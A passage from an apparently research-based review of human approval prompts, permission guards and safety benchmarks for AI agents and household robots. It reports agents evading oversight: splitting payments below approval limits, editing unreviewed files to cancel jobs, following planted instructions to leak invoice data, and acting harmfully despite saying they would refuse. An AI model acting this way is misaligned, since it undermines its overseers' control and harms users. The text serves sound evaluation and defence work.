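*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of file damage. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give enough information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information helps reviewers. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Planted instructions lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into "report.csv", and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows what is in the file.

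Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four screens, shown in the table.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
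| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Also stating the combined effect reduced unsafe approvals further, but that reduction could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Stating the combined effect also didn't help when the danger depended on several linked steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with both the log and the summary.

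These volunteers stopped 45% of unsafe requests even with the plainest prompt, far more than Anthropic's testers did. They had only 12 decisions to make and soon learned that unsafe requests were common, whereas real users might see one unsafe request in a thousand.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people with no professional software background, who are closer to the owners of household robots. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. One group decided whether to allow each action, another decided only the cases that a model escalated, and the last set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action before the day began.

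People who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested actions. In the escalation group, the model referred all seven to the user, but people still blocked only 53.9%. The group with standing rules blocked the fewest, 39.6%, although its difference from the escalation group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The standing rules failed mainly because people rarely used them to decide in advance. They set 114 of 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

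Participants sometimes approved actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. This happened in 24 of the 56 cases where they were asked about such an action. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, but an approval under time pressure isn't always a considered choice. Approval therefore doesn't always make an action authorised, though it's fair to say it does for the call to the airport, which nearly everyone approved. Participants in all three groups also reported high control, so feeling in control is a poor sign of actual protection.

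### Designs that save attention

The simplest way to save a reviewer's attention is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* compares a guard that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates five hundred. The second is not necessarily safer, because its routine questions use up attention that the reviewer will need for the one dangerous action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) adds that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones matter. In one of its scenarios, an agent split a payment into pieces small enough to need no approval. A limit on the total closed this gap.

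It also matters whether the guard blocks an action or asks a person about it. If auto mode had passed its objections to Anthropic's testers, and they had decided as they did in the study, they would have stopped 137 dangerous commands instead of the 937 that auto mode blocked on its own. A warning would probably have made many of them check more carefully, but the difference is still a reason to block the clearest cases outright. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases where the monitor lacks evidence, with a statement of what is missing.

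Another option is to ask a person to approve whole plans. One decision can replace dozens, and people seem more willing to object to a plan than to a single command. The software then has to check that the agent keeps to the approved plan. If the plan is to put a walking frame beside its owner's chair, the approval shouldn't allow the agent to put it in a closet.

When the agent needs to ask about an action, the prompt should show exactly what the agent will do and how far the effects will reach. For example, it should read "Lock Anna's walking frame in the hall closet, where she can't reach it" instead of "Move object 14 to location 3", which doesn't give a resident enough information to judge the action.

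For software, the system can sometimes find out what a command would do by running it in an isolated copy. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a database update that would also have deleted three tables. A report on the trial run showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, which was enough for the approver to block the command without reading the program behind it. The median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw record. The approver was a model, but a person would also find the shorter report easier to read. A robot can't test its actions on a copy of a real flat, although it could simulate some movements.

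Detailed prompts have a cost. Compared with the short description, Hossain and colleagues' best screen led people to approve 30.8 percentage points fewer unsafe requests and 5.8 points fewer harmless ones, and it doubled the decision time. If a miss is again 99 times as bad as a needless block, and h is the share of unsafe requests, the better screen is worth using when:

h × 0.308 × 99 > (1 − h) × 0.058

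This holds if more than about one request in 530 is unsafe, even before counting the extra time. Designers should therefore reserve such screens for actions with a real chance of harm, and use something quicker for low-risk tasks such as putting away mugs.

The agent can also remove unworkable options before asking the user, as STARS does. In Kirk and colleagues' tests, users accepted 69% of STARS's proposals in the kitchen, up from 33% with the older method, and 94% when storing groceries, up from 62%. But a user who accepts nearly every proposal may also accept an unsafe one, so better proposals could make approval fatigue worse.

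An organisation can check whether reviewers are still paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject or edit the agent's proposals, and occasionally planting a wrong proposal that the system blocks before it takes effect. If reviewers approve everything within a second, the agent is in practice working without supervision.

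### The oversight duty in the EU AI Act

European law will require human oversight for some AI systems. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

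- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

Article 14 rightly mentions automation bias, but awareness alone may have little effect. A reviewer can know about approval fatigue and still stop reading after the fiftieth prompt. The article sets no limit on the number of prompts and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Its requirement to stop safely is more concrete. For example, a robot carrying a pan of hot oil would have to put it down safely, not just cut power to its arm.

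The duty will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products subject to EU safety laws. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms the 2027 date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. A July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), set the new dates. According to its preamble, delays in technical standards and national arrangements had made compliance harder than expected.

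The kitchen robot may fall outside the duty. Being a "safety component" is one ground for calling a system high-risk, and the preamble excludes systems meant only for user assistance or convenience from that term.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Two reviewers should catch more mistakes than one, but if both are inattentive, they could still miss most of them. If each caught 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, and they worked independently, together they would catch only about 25%.

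## How the checks are tested

The same check can do well in one test and badly in another. Its score depends on which actions the testers include, how they decide which are harmful, and whether they count actions that never reached the check.

### What to measure

A test should measure how many harmful actions the check misses, how many harmless ones it blocks, and how much useful work the agent still finishes. It should also measure how long the check takes and what it costs to run. The miss rate is not enough on its own, because a check that blocks every action misses no harmful ones.

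Testers can count errors per action or per task. Suppose a guard blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as auto mode did in Anthropic's March 2026 test, and a job takes 50 actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one needless block during the job is:

1 − 0.996⁵⁰ ≈ 0.18

A rate that sounds negligible per action would therefore affect nearly one job in five.

In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six guards on the same simulated household robot, with GPT-4o planning its actions. They gave the robot 300 harmless and 300 harmful instructions, and disguised the harmful ones with five known methods for getting past a model's refusals. The table shows some of the results in per cent.

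| Guard | Harmful tasks never interrupted | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmless tasks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7 | – | 64.8 |
| AgentSpec (rules in code) | 80.5 | 35.6 | 3.4 | 63.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, plan and image | 66.1 | 34.1 | 11.7 | 57.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, plan only | 44.4 | 21.2 | 21.7 | 53.0 |
| EMBGuard, plan only | 38.0 | 19.6 | 31.1 | 45.8 |
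| RoboSafe (checks every movement) | 7.2 | 5.8 | 91.0 | 11.3 |

RoboSafe has by far the lowest miss rate, but it blocked 91% of the harmless tasks. The robot did little harm mainly because it carried out few tasks of any kind. If it received equal numbers of harmful and harmless tasks, the robot would carry out about 51 harmful tasks for every 100 harmless ones with RoboSafe, compared with about 40 with Llama Guard reading only the plan.

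Without a guard, the robot carried out fewer than half of the harmful tasks, but it also completed only 65% of the harmless ones, so it probably seemed safe partly because it was incompetent. A tester who left out this run would credit the guard with stopping harmful tasks that the robot would have failed at anyway.

Llama Guard missed more unsafe instructions when it was also given the robot's camera image. Wang and colleagues suggest that the ordinary household objects in the image distract the guard from the instruction. In the kitchen example, a camera image could reveal the walking frame, but including it may also make the guard more likely to miss the danger.

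Average task time can be a misleading measure of the delay a guard adds, because blocked tasks end early and a guard that blocks many tasks can lower the average. One version of EMBGuard, which read the instruction before the robot planned anything, cut the average time for harmless tasks by 4%. Timing only the guard avoids this problem. Measured this way, Llama Guard and EMBGuard took at most 0.6 seconds per task, and RoboSafe took about 23 seconds.

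### Actions that never reach the check

A check can't stop an action that it doesn't examine. Let c be its coverage, meaning the share of harmful actions that reach it, and s the share of those that it catches:

share caught overall = c × s

If 60% of harmful actions reach a check and it catches 80% of those, it catches 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of all harmful actions. A test that fed actions straight to the check would measure a miss rate of 20%, but the miss rate in use would be 52%. Even a perfect check would catch only the 60% that reach it.

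Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure which of a software agent's actions a check examines. An agent program carries out 15 fixed actions, replayed without a language model so that every run is the same. A sensor in the operating system's kernel records what happened, and guardscope compares that record with the check's log. It then labels each action as checked, bypassed or prevented. "Prevented" means that something other than the check stopped the action, such as a block on network connections.

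In one run, the researchers combined the agent program's own permission rules with a gateway that checks traffic to its tools. These examined all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included writing files directly and opening network connections, took effect unchecked. In another run, a control in the core of the operating system examined seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls. The two arrangements would have covered 14 of the 15 actions between them, but the researchers did not test them together.

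The two kinds of control also have different information. A gateway receives the tool's name and arguments. A control in the operating system can detect that a program opened a certain file, but not which tool call led to it or what the user had asked for, so it could enforce a ban on opening the password file but would struggle to enforce a rule that depends on the user's request.

These counts don't estimate c for a real agent, because the test used four of the 15 routes the researchers identified, and a real agent would use each route more or less often than the test did. An action counted as "checked" passed through the check, but the check may still have misclassified it. A developer needs both c and s, and most published tests report only s.

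### How often a block is right

Harmful actions are rare in ordinary work, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct blocks. Take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a guard with a miss rate of 17% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%:

- It blocks 83 harmful actions and misses 17.
- It blocks 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless actions, which is about 400.

The guard makes about 483 blocks, and 83 of them, or about one in six, are right. With h for the share of harmful actions, m for the miss rate and f for the false-positive rate, the general formula is:

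P(harmful, given a block) = h(1 − m) ÷ (h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f)

The share of blocks that are correct depends heavily on h, the fraction of actions that are harmful. With the same guard, about 68% of blocks are correct if one action in 100 is harmful, but only 2% are if one in 10,000 is.

A guard that makes about five needless blocks for each harmful action it stops can still be worth having if the harmful action would delete a database and a needless block requires only one retry. But a user who sees mostly false alarms may start overriding blocks without reading them, including some of the 83 correct ones.

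Because harmful actions are rare, testing on real actions also takes a lot of labeling. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, testers would have to label about 100,000 actions to find 100 harmful ones. They usually collect or invent harmful cases instead, as Naihin and colleagues did for AutoGPT.

### What 52 cases can show

The 17% in this example comes from Anthropic's 52 real cases of overstepping, of which the guard missed about nine. For x misses in n cases, with p = x ÷ n and z = 1.96, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is:

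(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With x = 9 and n = 52, the interval runs from about 9% to 30%, so the guard in the example might miss anywhere from about 9 to 30 of the 100 harmful actions. The false-positive rate is much more certain because it comes from 10,000 tool calls. About 40 needless blocks give an interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%.

Narrowing the estimate of the miss rate to about five percentage points either way would take around 220 cases.

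If none of n independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero, with a 95% upper limit of roughly 3 ÷ n. The test that Anthropic commissioned ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 prompt injections succeeded. The limit is about 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, but about 4% if repeats of a scenario nearly always end the same way, because the test is then closer to 72 independent attacks.

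Confidence intervals don't correct for how the testers found their cases. Anthropic's set could include only oversteps that someone noticed. A guard may well miss more of the unnoticed ones, because what made them hard for people to spot could also make them hard for the guard to detect.

### Why auto mode scored 17% and 81%

In an independent test from April 2026, auto mode had a miss rate of 81%. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for a benchmark, AmPermBench. In each, the user wants something reasonable but leaves room for misunderstanding. The agent has to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. The requests vary in how directly the user asks, how many items the wording could cover, and whether the items belong to a test system or a live one.

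The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode stopped 27 of the 142 unsafe ones and let 115 through:

115 ÷ (115 + 27) ≈ 81%

It also blocked 22 of the 111 safe actions, or about 20%. The 95% interval for the miss rate is 74–87%, far above the 9–30% for Anthropic's test. This gap is too large to be due to chance, and three other factors explain it.

One is coverage. Auto mode did not review edits to files inside the project folder. In the benchmark, some of those files controlled the jobs and stored data. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it sometimes opened the file that listed the jobs and edited the list. Of the 142 unsafe actions, 51 were file edits of this kind, and auto mode allowed all of them without review. The guard examined the remaining 91 and caught 27:

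(91 ÷ 142) × (27 ÷ 91) ≈ 0.64 × 0.30 ≈ 0.19

The same coverage formula gives the 19% that auto mode caught. Anthropic's 17% measures the guard's own verdicts, so it is more fairly compared with the 70% of reviewed actions that the guard missed here.

Differences in the scenarios explain much of the remaining gap between the two rates. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden items with nearly identical names side by side to test the boundary of the user's permission. Anthropic's cases came from everyday work and had already seemed wrong to someone. Ji and colleagues present the two rates as results for different workloads, not as a contradiction.

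Some of the 115 misses may also be due to the labels rather than the guard. The answer key allows the agent to touch only items that match the user's ticket number, name and part of the system. In the broadest requests, the user writes "the stale jobs" without "my", but the key still forbids touching anyone else's jobs. Ji and colleagues describe the key as a mechanical application of what the user asked for, but Yang and colleagues found in their own run of the benchmark that such rules often go unstated.

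So neither figure is auto mode's true miss rate. The 17% is a better guide to how often it misses oversteps that people notice in ordinary coding. The 81% is a better guide when requests are vague and the workspace is full of other people's things, which is closer to the situation in a shared kitchen.

In Yang and colleagues' rerun, a newer version of the guard missed 54% of 24 cases, compared with 70% earlier. With so few cases, the confidence interval runs from about 35% to 72%, so the guard may not have improved.

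The results of the same rerun also depended on the agent. Only 13 of Claude Code's 128 tasks, about 10%, ended with a forbidden change, because the agent rarely attempted one. With OpenAI's Codex, 54 tasks did, or 42%. Users care mostly about these rates, but the rates would change if the developer replaced the agent's model and kept the same guard.

### Household tasks in a simulator

Yin, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeAgentBench*, wrote 750 tasks for a simulated household robot, 450 of them hazardous. The ten kinds of hazard include fire, electric shock and poisoning. There are three types of task:

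- 600 short, detailed tasks, such as breaking a vase, half of them hazardous and half safe
- 100 hazardous tasks, each worded at four levels from vague ("Causing harm to property") to concrete
- 50 longer tasks with a hidden risk, such as cooking a potato and then watering a plant, where the robot has to turn off the burner within two steps of turning it on

The benchmark scores a task in two ways. Program code compares the final state of the simulator with the goal, for example by checking whether a vase is broken. GPT-4 also reads the robot's plan and judges whether it would have worked. The second method is necessary because the simulator doesn't represent some states, such as "wet", so code can't detect whether the robot poured water on something.

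The two methods can give very different results. For one robot planner, Lota-Bench, the success rate on detailed hazardous tasks was 60% when checked by code and 38% when judged by GPT-4. For another, MLDT, it was 54% by code and 69% by GPT-4.

In the 2024 results, which are now out of date, the most cautious of nine planners using GPT-4 refused 10% of the detailed hazardous tasks, and five refused none. One of those five, CoELA, still caused little harm because two-thirds of its planned steps could not be carried out. Yin and colleagues used the safe tasks to distinguish bad planning from caution, and found that bad planning explained more of the low harm rates than refusal or deliberate failure did.

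The guard comparison by Wang and colleagues, from October 2026, used instructions from this collection. Its guards are recent, but its first planner, GPT-4o, is an old model, and its second, DeepSeek-V3.2, dates from 2025. The comparison is therefore more informative about the guards than about how a current robot would behave.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* reports a test of a newer model on real hardware, in which Grover (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a robot arm in 15 hazardous trials. The model refused none of them and completed the harmful action in four. When it was shown the same starting images and asked beforehand whether it would carry out each instruction, it declined all 15 hazardous instructions and none of 15 harmless ones.

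With only fifteen trials, a true refusal rate of up to about 20% would be compatible with this result. Even so, the contrast is large, since the model would have scored perfectly if it had only been asked what it would do. The result also suggests a simple check: asking the model about the instruction in a separate step before letting it move the arm.

### Openly harmful requests

In *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), the harmful request comes from the user. The benchmark has 110 basic tasks, and variations in wording and detail bring the total to 440. The tasks cover 11 categories, including fraud, harassment, disinformation and hate. In one task, the user asks the agent to find someone who makes fake passports and order one.

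Each harmful task is paired with a similar harmless one. The harmless version of the passport order asks the agent to find a consulate's website and report a lost passport by email. A model that fails both tasks is incompetent, while one that completes only the harmless task is probably refusing the harmful one. The same pairs could test a check, because a good check would block the passport order and allow the lost-passport report.

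The scoring relies very little on a model judge. For the passport task, code checks whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. The judge then checks only whether the email asks for the passport. An agent gets partial credit for completing some steps, so the score reflects how much of the harmful task it completed as well as whether it refused.

The published scores are also for models that are long out of date, and they should not be used for current ones. When asked plainly in 2024, Mistral Large 2 refused about 1% of the harmful requests, GPT-4o refused 49% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85%.

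AgentHarm's requests are explicitly malicious, so their wording makes them easier for a check to catch. In the StepGuard comparison, text filters did better than action guards on such requests. A filter could score very well on AgentHarm and still let through the answer about the walking frame.

### Ordinary computer tasks with a hazard added

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests the opposite case, in which the user's request is harmless and the danger lies in the environment the agent works in. The researchers took 40 existing computer tasks that their agent could already complete and made 45 riskier versions without changing the instructions. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, and the researchers added visits to other websites. The agent can delete only the YouTube entries or take a shortcut and delete everything.

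Code then checks whether the agent finished the task and whether the things it should have left alone are still intact. Depending on the task, the code might compare files with their originals or look for changed permissions. A tester therefore doesn't need a model to decide whether the result was safe.

The benchmark also has 324 single actions that people labelled as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. The best of four guards used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and labelled 79.9% of them correctly. The researchers then put this guard in front of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran the 45 complete tasks.

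| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 | 28 |
| Completed unsafely | 17 | 15 |
| Stopped after repeated blocks | – | 2 |

The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. Differences this small could be entirely due to chance.

The guard did less than its average accuracy of 79.9% would suggest because that average comes mostly from easier actions. It labelled all the ordinary actions correctly, and most of the openly unsafe ones. But on the 58 actions taken from the riskier tasks, the four guards were right only 43–57% of the time. A guard that answered "allowed" every time would have scored 53%, since 31 of those 58 actions were allowed.

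The models in this test are about a year old. Stronger models would probably do better, but the lesson about averages would still apply to them.

### Language models as graders

People are slow to grade thousands of actions, so researchers often use a language model instead, then usually compare a sample of its grades with human ones. In SafeAgentBench, GPT-4 agreed with people on 90–92% of judgements. For AmPermBench, Claude Opus applied the answer key, and a person agreed with it on 44 of 50 actions. Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only from 81.0% to 79.6%.

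Agreement of about 90% is good enough when harm is common. When harm is rare, it can ruin the result. Let r be the true share of harmful cases, a the share of harmful cases that the grader overlooks, and b the share of harmless cases that it wrongly marks as harmful:

reported share = r(1 − a) + (1 − r)b

If a grader misses 10% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, it would report 11.6% of outputs as harmful when the true share is 2%. Most of the outputs it flags would be harmless.

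Comparisons are more reliable. If the grader has the same error rates on two systems, the reported difference between them is the true difference multiplied by (1 − a − b), or 0.8 in this example. The errors shrink the difference but can't create one. In the flagged sessions that Anthropic had a model grade, serious unrequested harm was more common under manual approval than in auto mode. Anthropic does not report how often the grader's judgments match people's, so the direction of that difference is more trustworthy than the exact percentages, unless the grader's error rates differed between the two kinds of session.

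A high agreement rate also can't reveal a fault in the answer key. The person who checked AmPermBench's labels used the same key as the model, so if the key wrongly forbade an action the user had never ruled out, both would mark it as forbidden.

The best way to reduce judging errors is to give the model less to decide. OSGuard compares files, and AgentHarm gives its judge one narrow question at a time. A judge that must decide whether a whole session was "harmful" has much more room for error. If the judge and the guard come from the same family of models, as they did in AmPermBench, the judge may also miss the same problems the guard misses. A detailed answer key reduces that risk.

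### Tests that the developer has not seen

Developers improve a check by studying its mistakes, so they need new cases to tell whether it has improved in general or only on the cases they studied. Andriushchenko and colleagues keep 30% of their tasks private for this reason.

In its test of auto mode, Apollo Research similarly gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks to learn from and kept another set back. The fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% covers both sets.

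If the old guard missed 12% of the unseen attacks as well, catching half of those and newly missing 2% of the rest would give a rate of:

0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02 ≈ 0.078

This is close to the overall 7%, so most of the improvement seems to be general. A tester should count new mistakes as well as old ones, because someone who looked only at the attacks the guard used to miss would expect the rate to halve to 6%.

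Attacks the guard hasn't seen before are still a fixed set, whereas a real attacker can watch what the guard blocks and try something else. Yang and colleagues note that their results don't cover attackers who adapt like this. A private test also becomes less reliable with use. Once a developer has used it to choose between several versions of a guard, the scores are slightly too high, even if nobody at the company has read any of the cases.

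### Few tests for unethical acts

Most of these tests check for danger, damage or crime. All ten hazards in SafeAgentBench involve harm to people or property. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes tests for household robots in general as covering physical hazards, mostly in simulators. AgentHarm includes hate and harassment, but only when a user openly asks for them. OSGuard covers one subtler wrong, reading private material the task doesn't require.

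There are exceptions. Azeem and colleagues tested robots for discrimination, Nakao and Takemoto included discrimination among their hospital instructions, and the ASIMOV benchmark has ethical dilemmas. But these are tests of the models that choose or judge actions, and they don't measure how much a filter or guard in front of a working robot would reduce discrimination.

One reason for the shortage is that danger is easier to score. A simulator can record that a vase is broken, but not that a guest feels snubbed. Discrimination is also harder to score because detecting it requires comparing how different people are treated.

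The tester can make this comparison by running the same scene many times and changing only the description of the guest. If the robot keeps away from 10% of hearing guests and 15% of deaf ones, the tester would need about 680 runs for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A check would need the same kind of test, because it might block harmless requests more often when they concern certain people.

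Other wrongs are easier to test for, and OSGuard's method would suit the kitchen robot well. The tester would leave the instruction as "tidy the kitchen" and add a walking frame and a flatmate's unopened letter to the room. Afterwards, a program would verify that the kitchen is tidy, the frame is within its owner's reach and the letter is still on the table. The tester would also run a version in which the owner has asked the robot to put the frame away, to see whether the check blocks everything that involves a walking frame.
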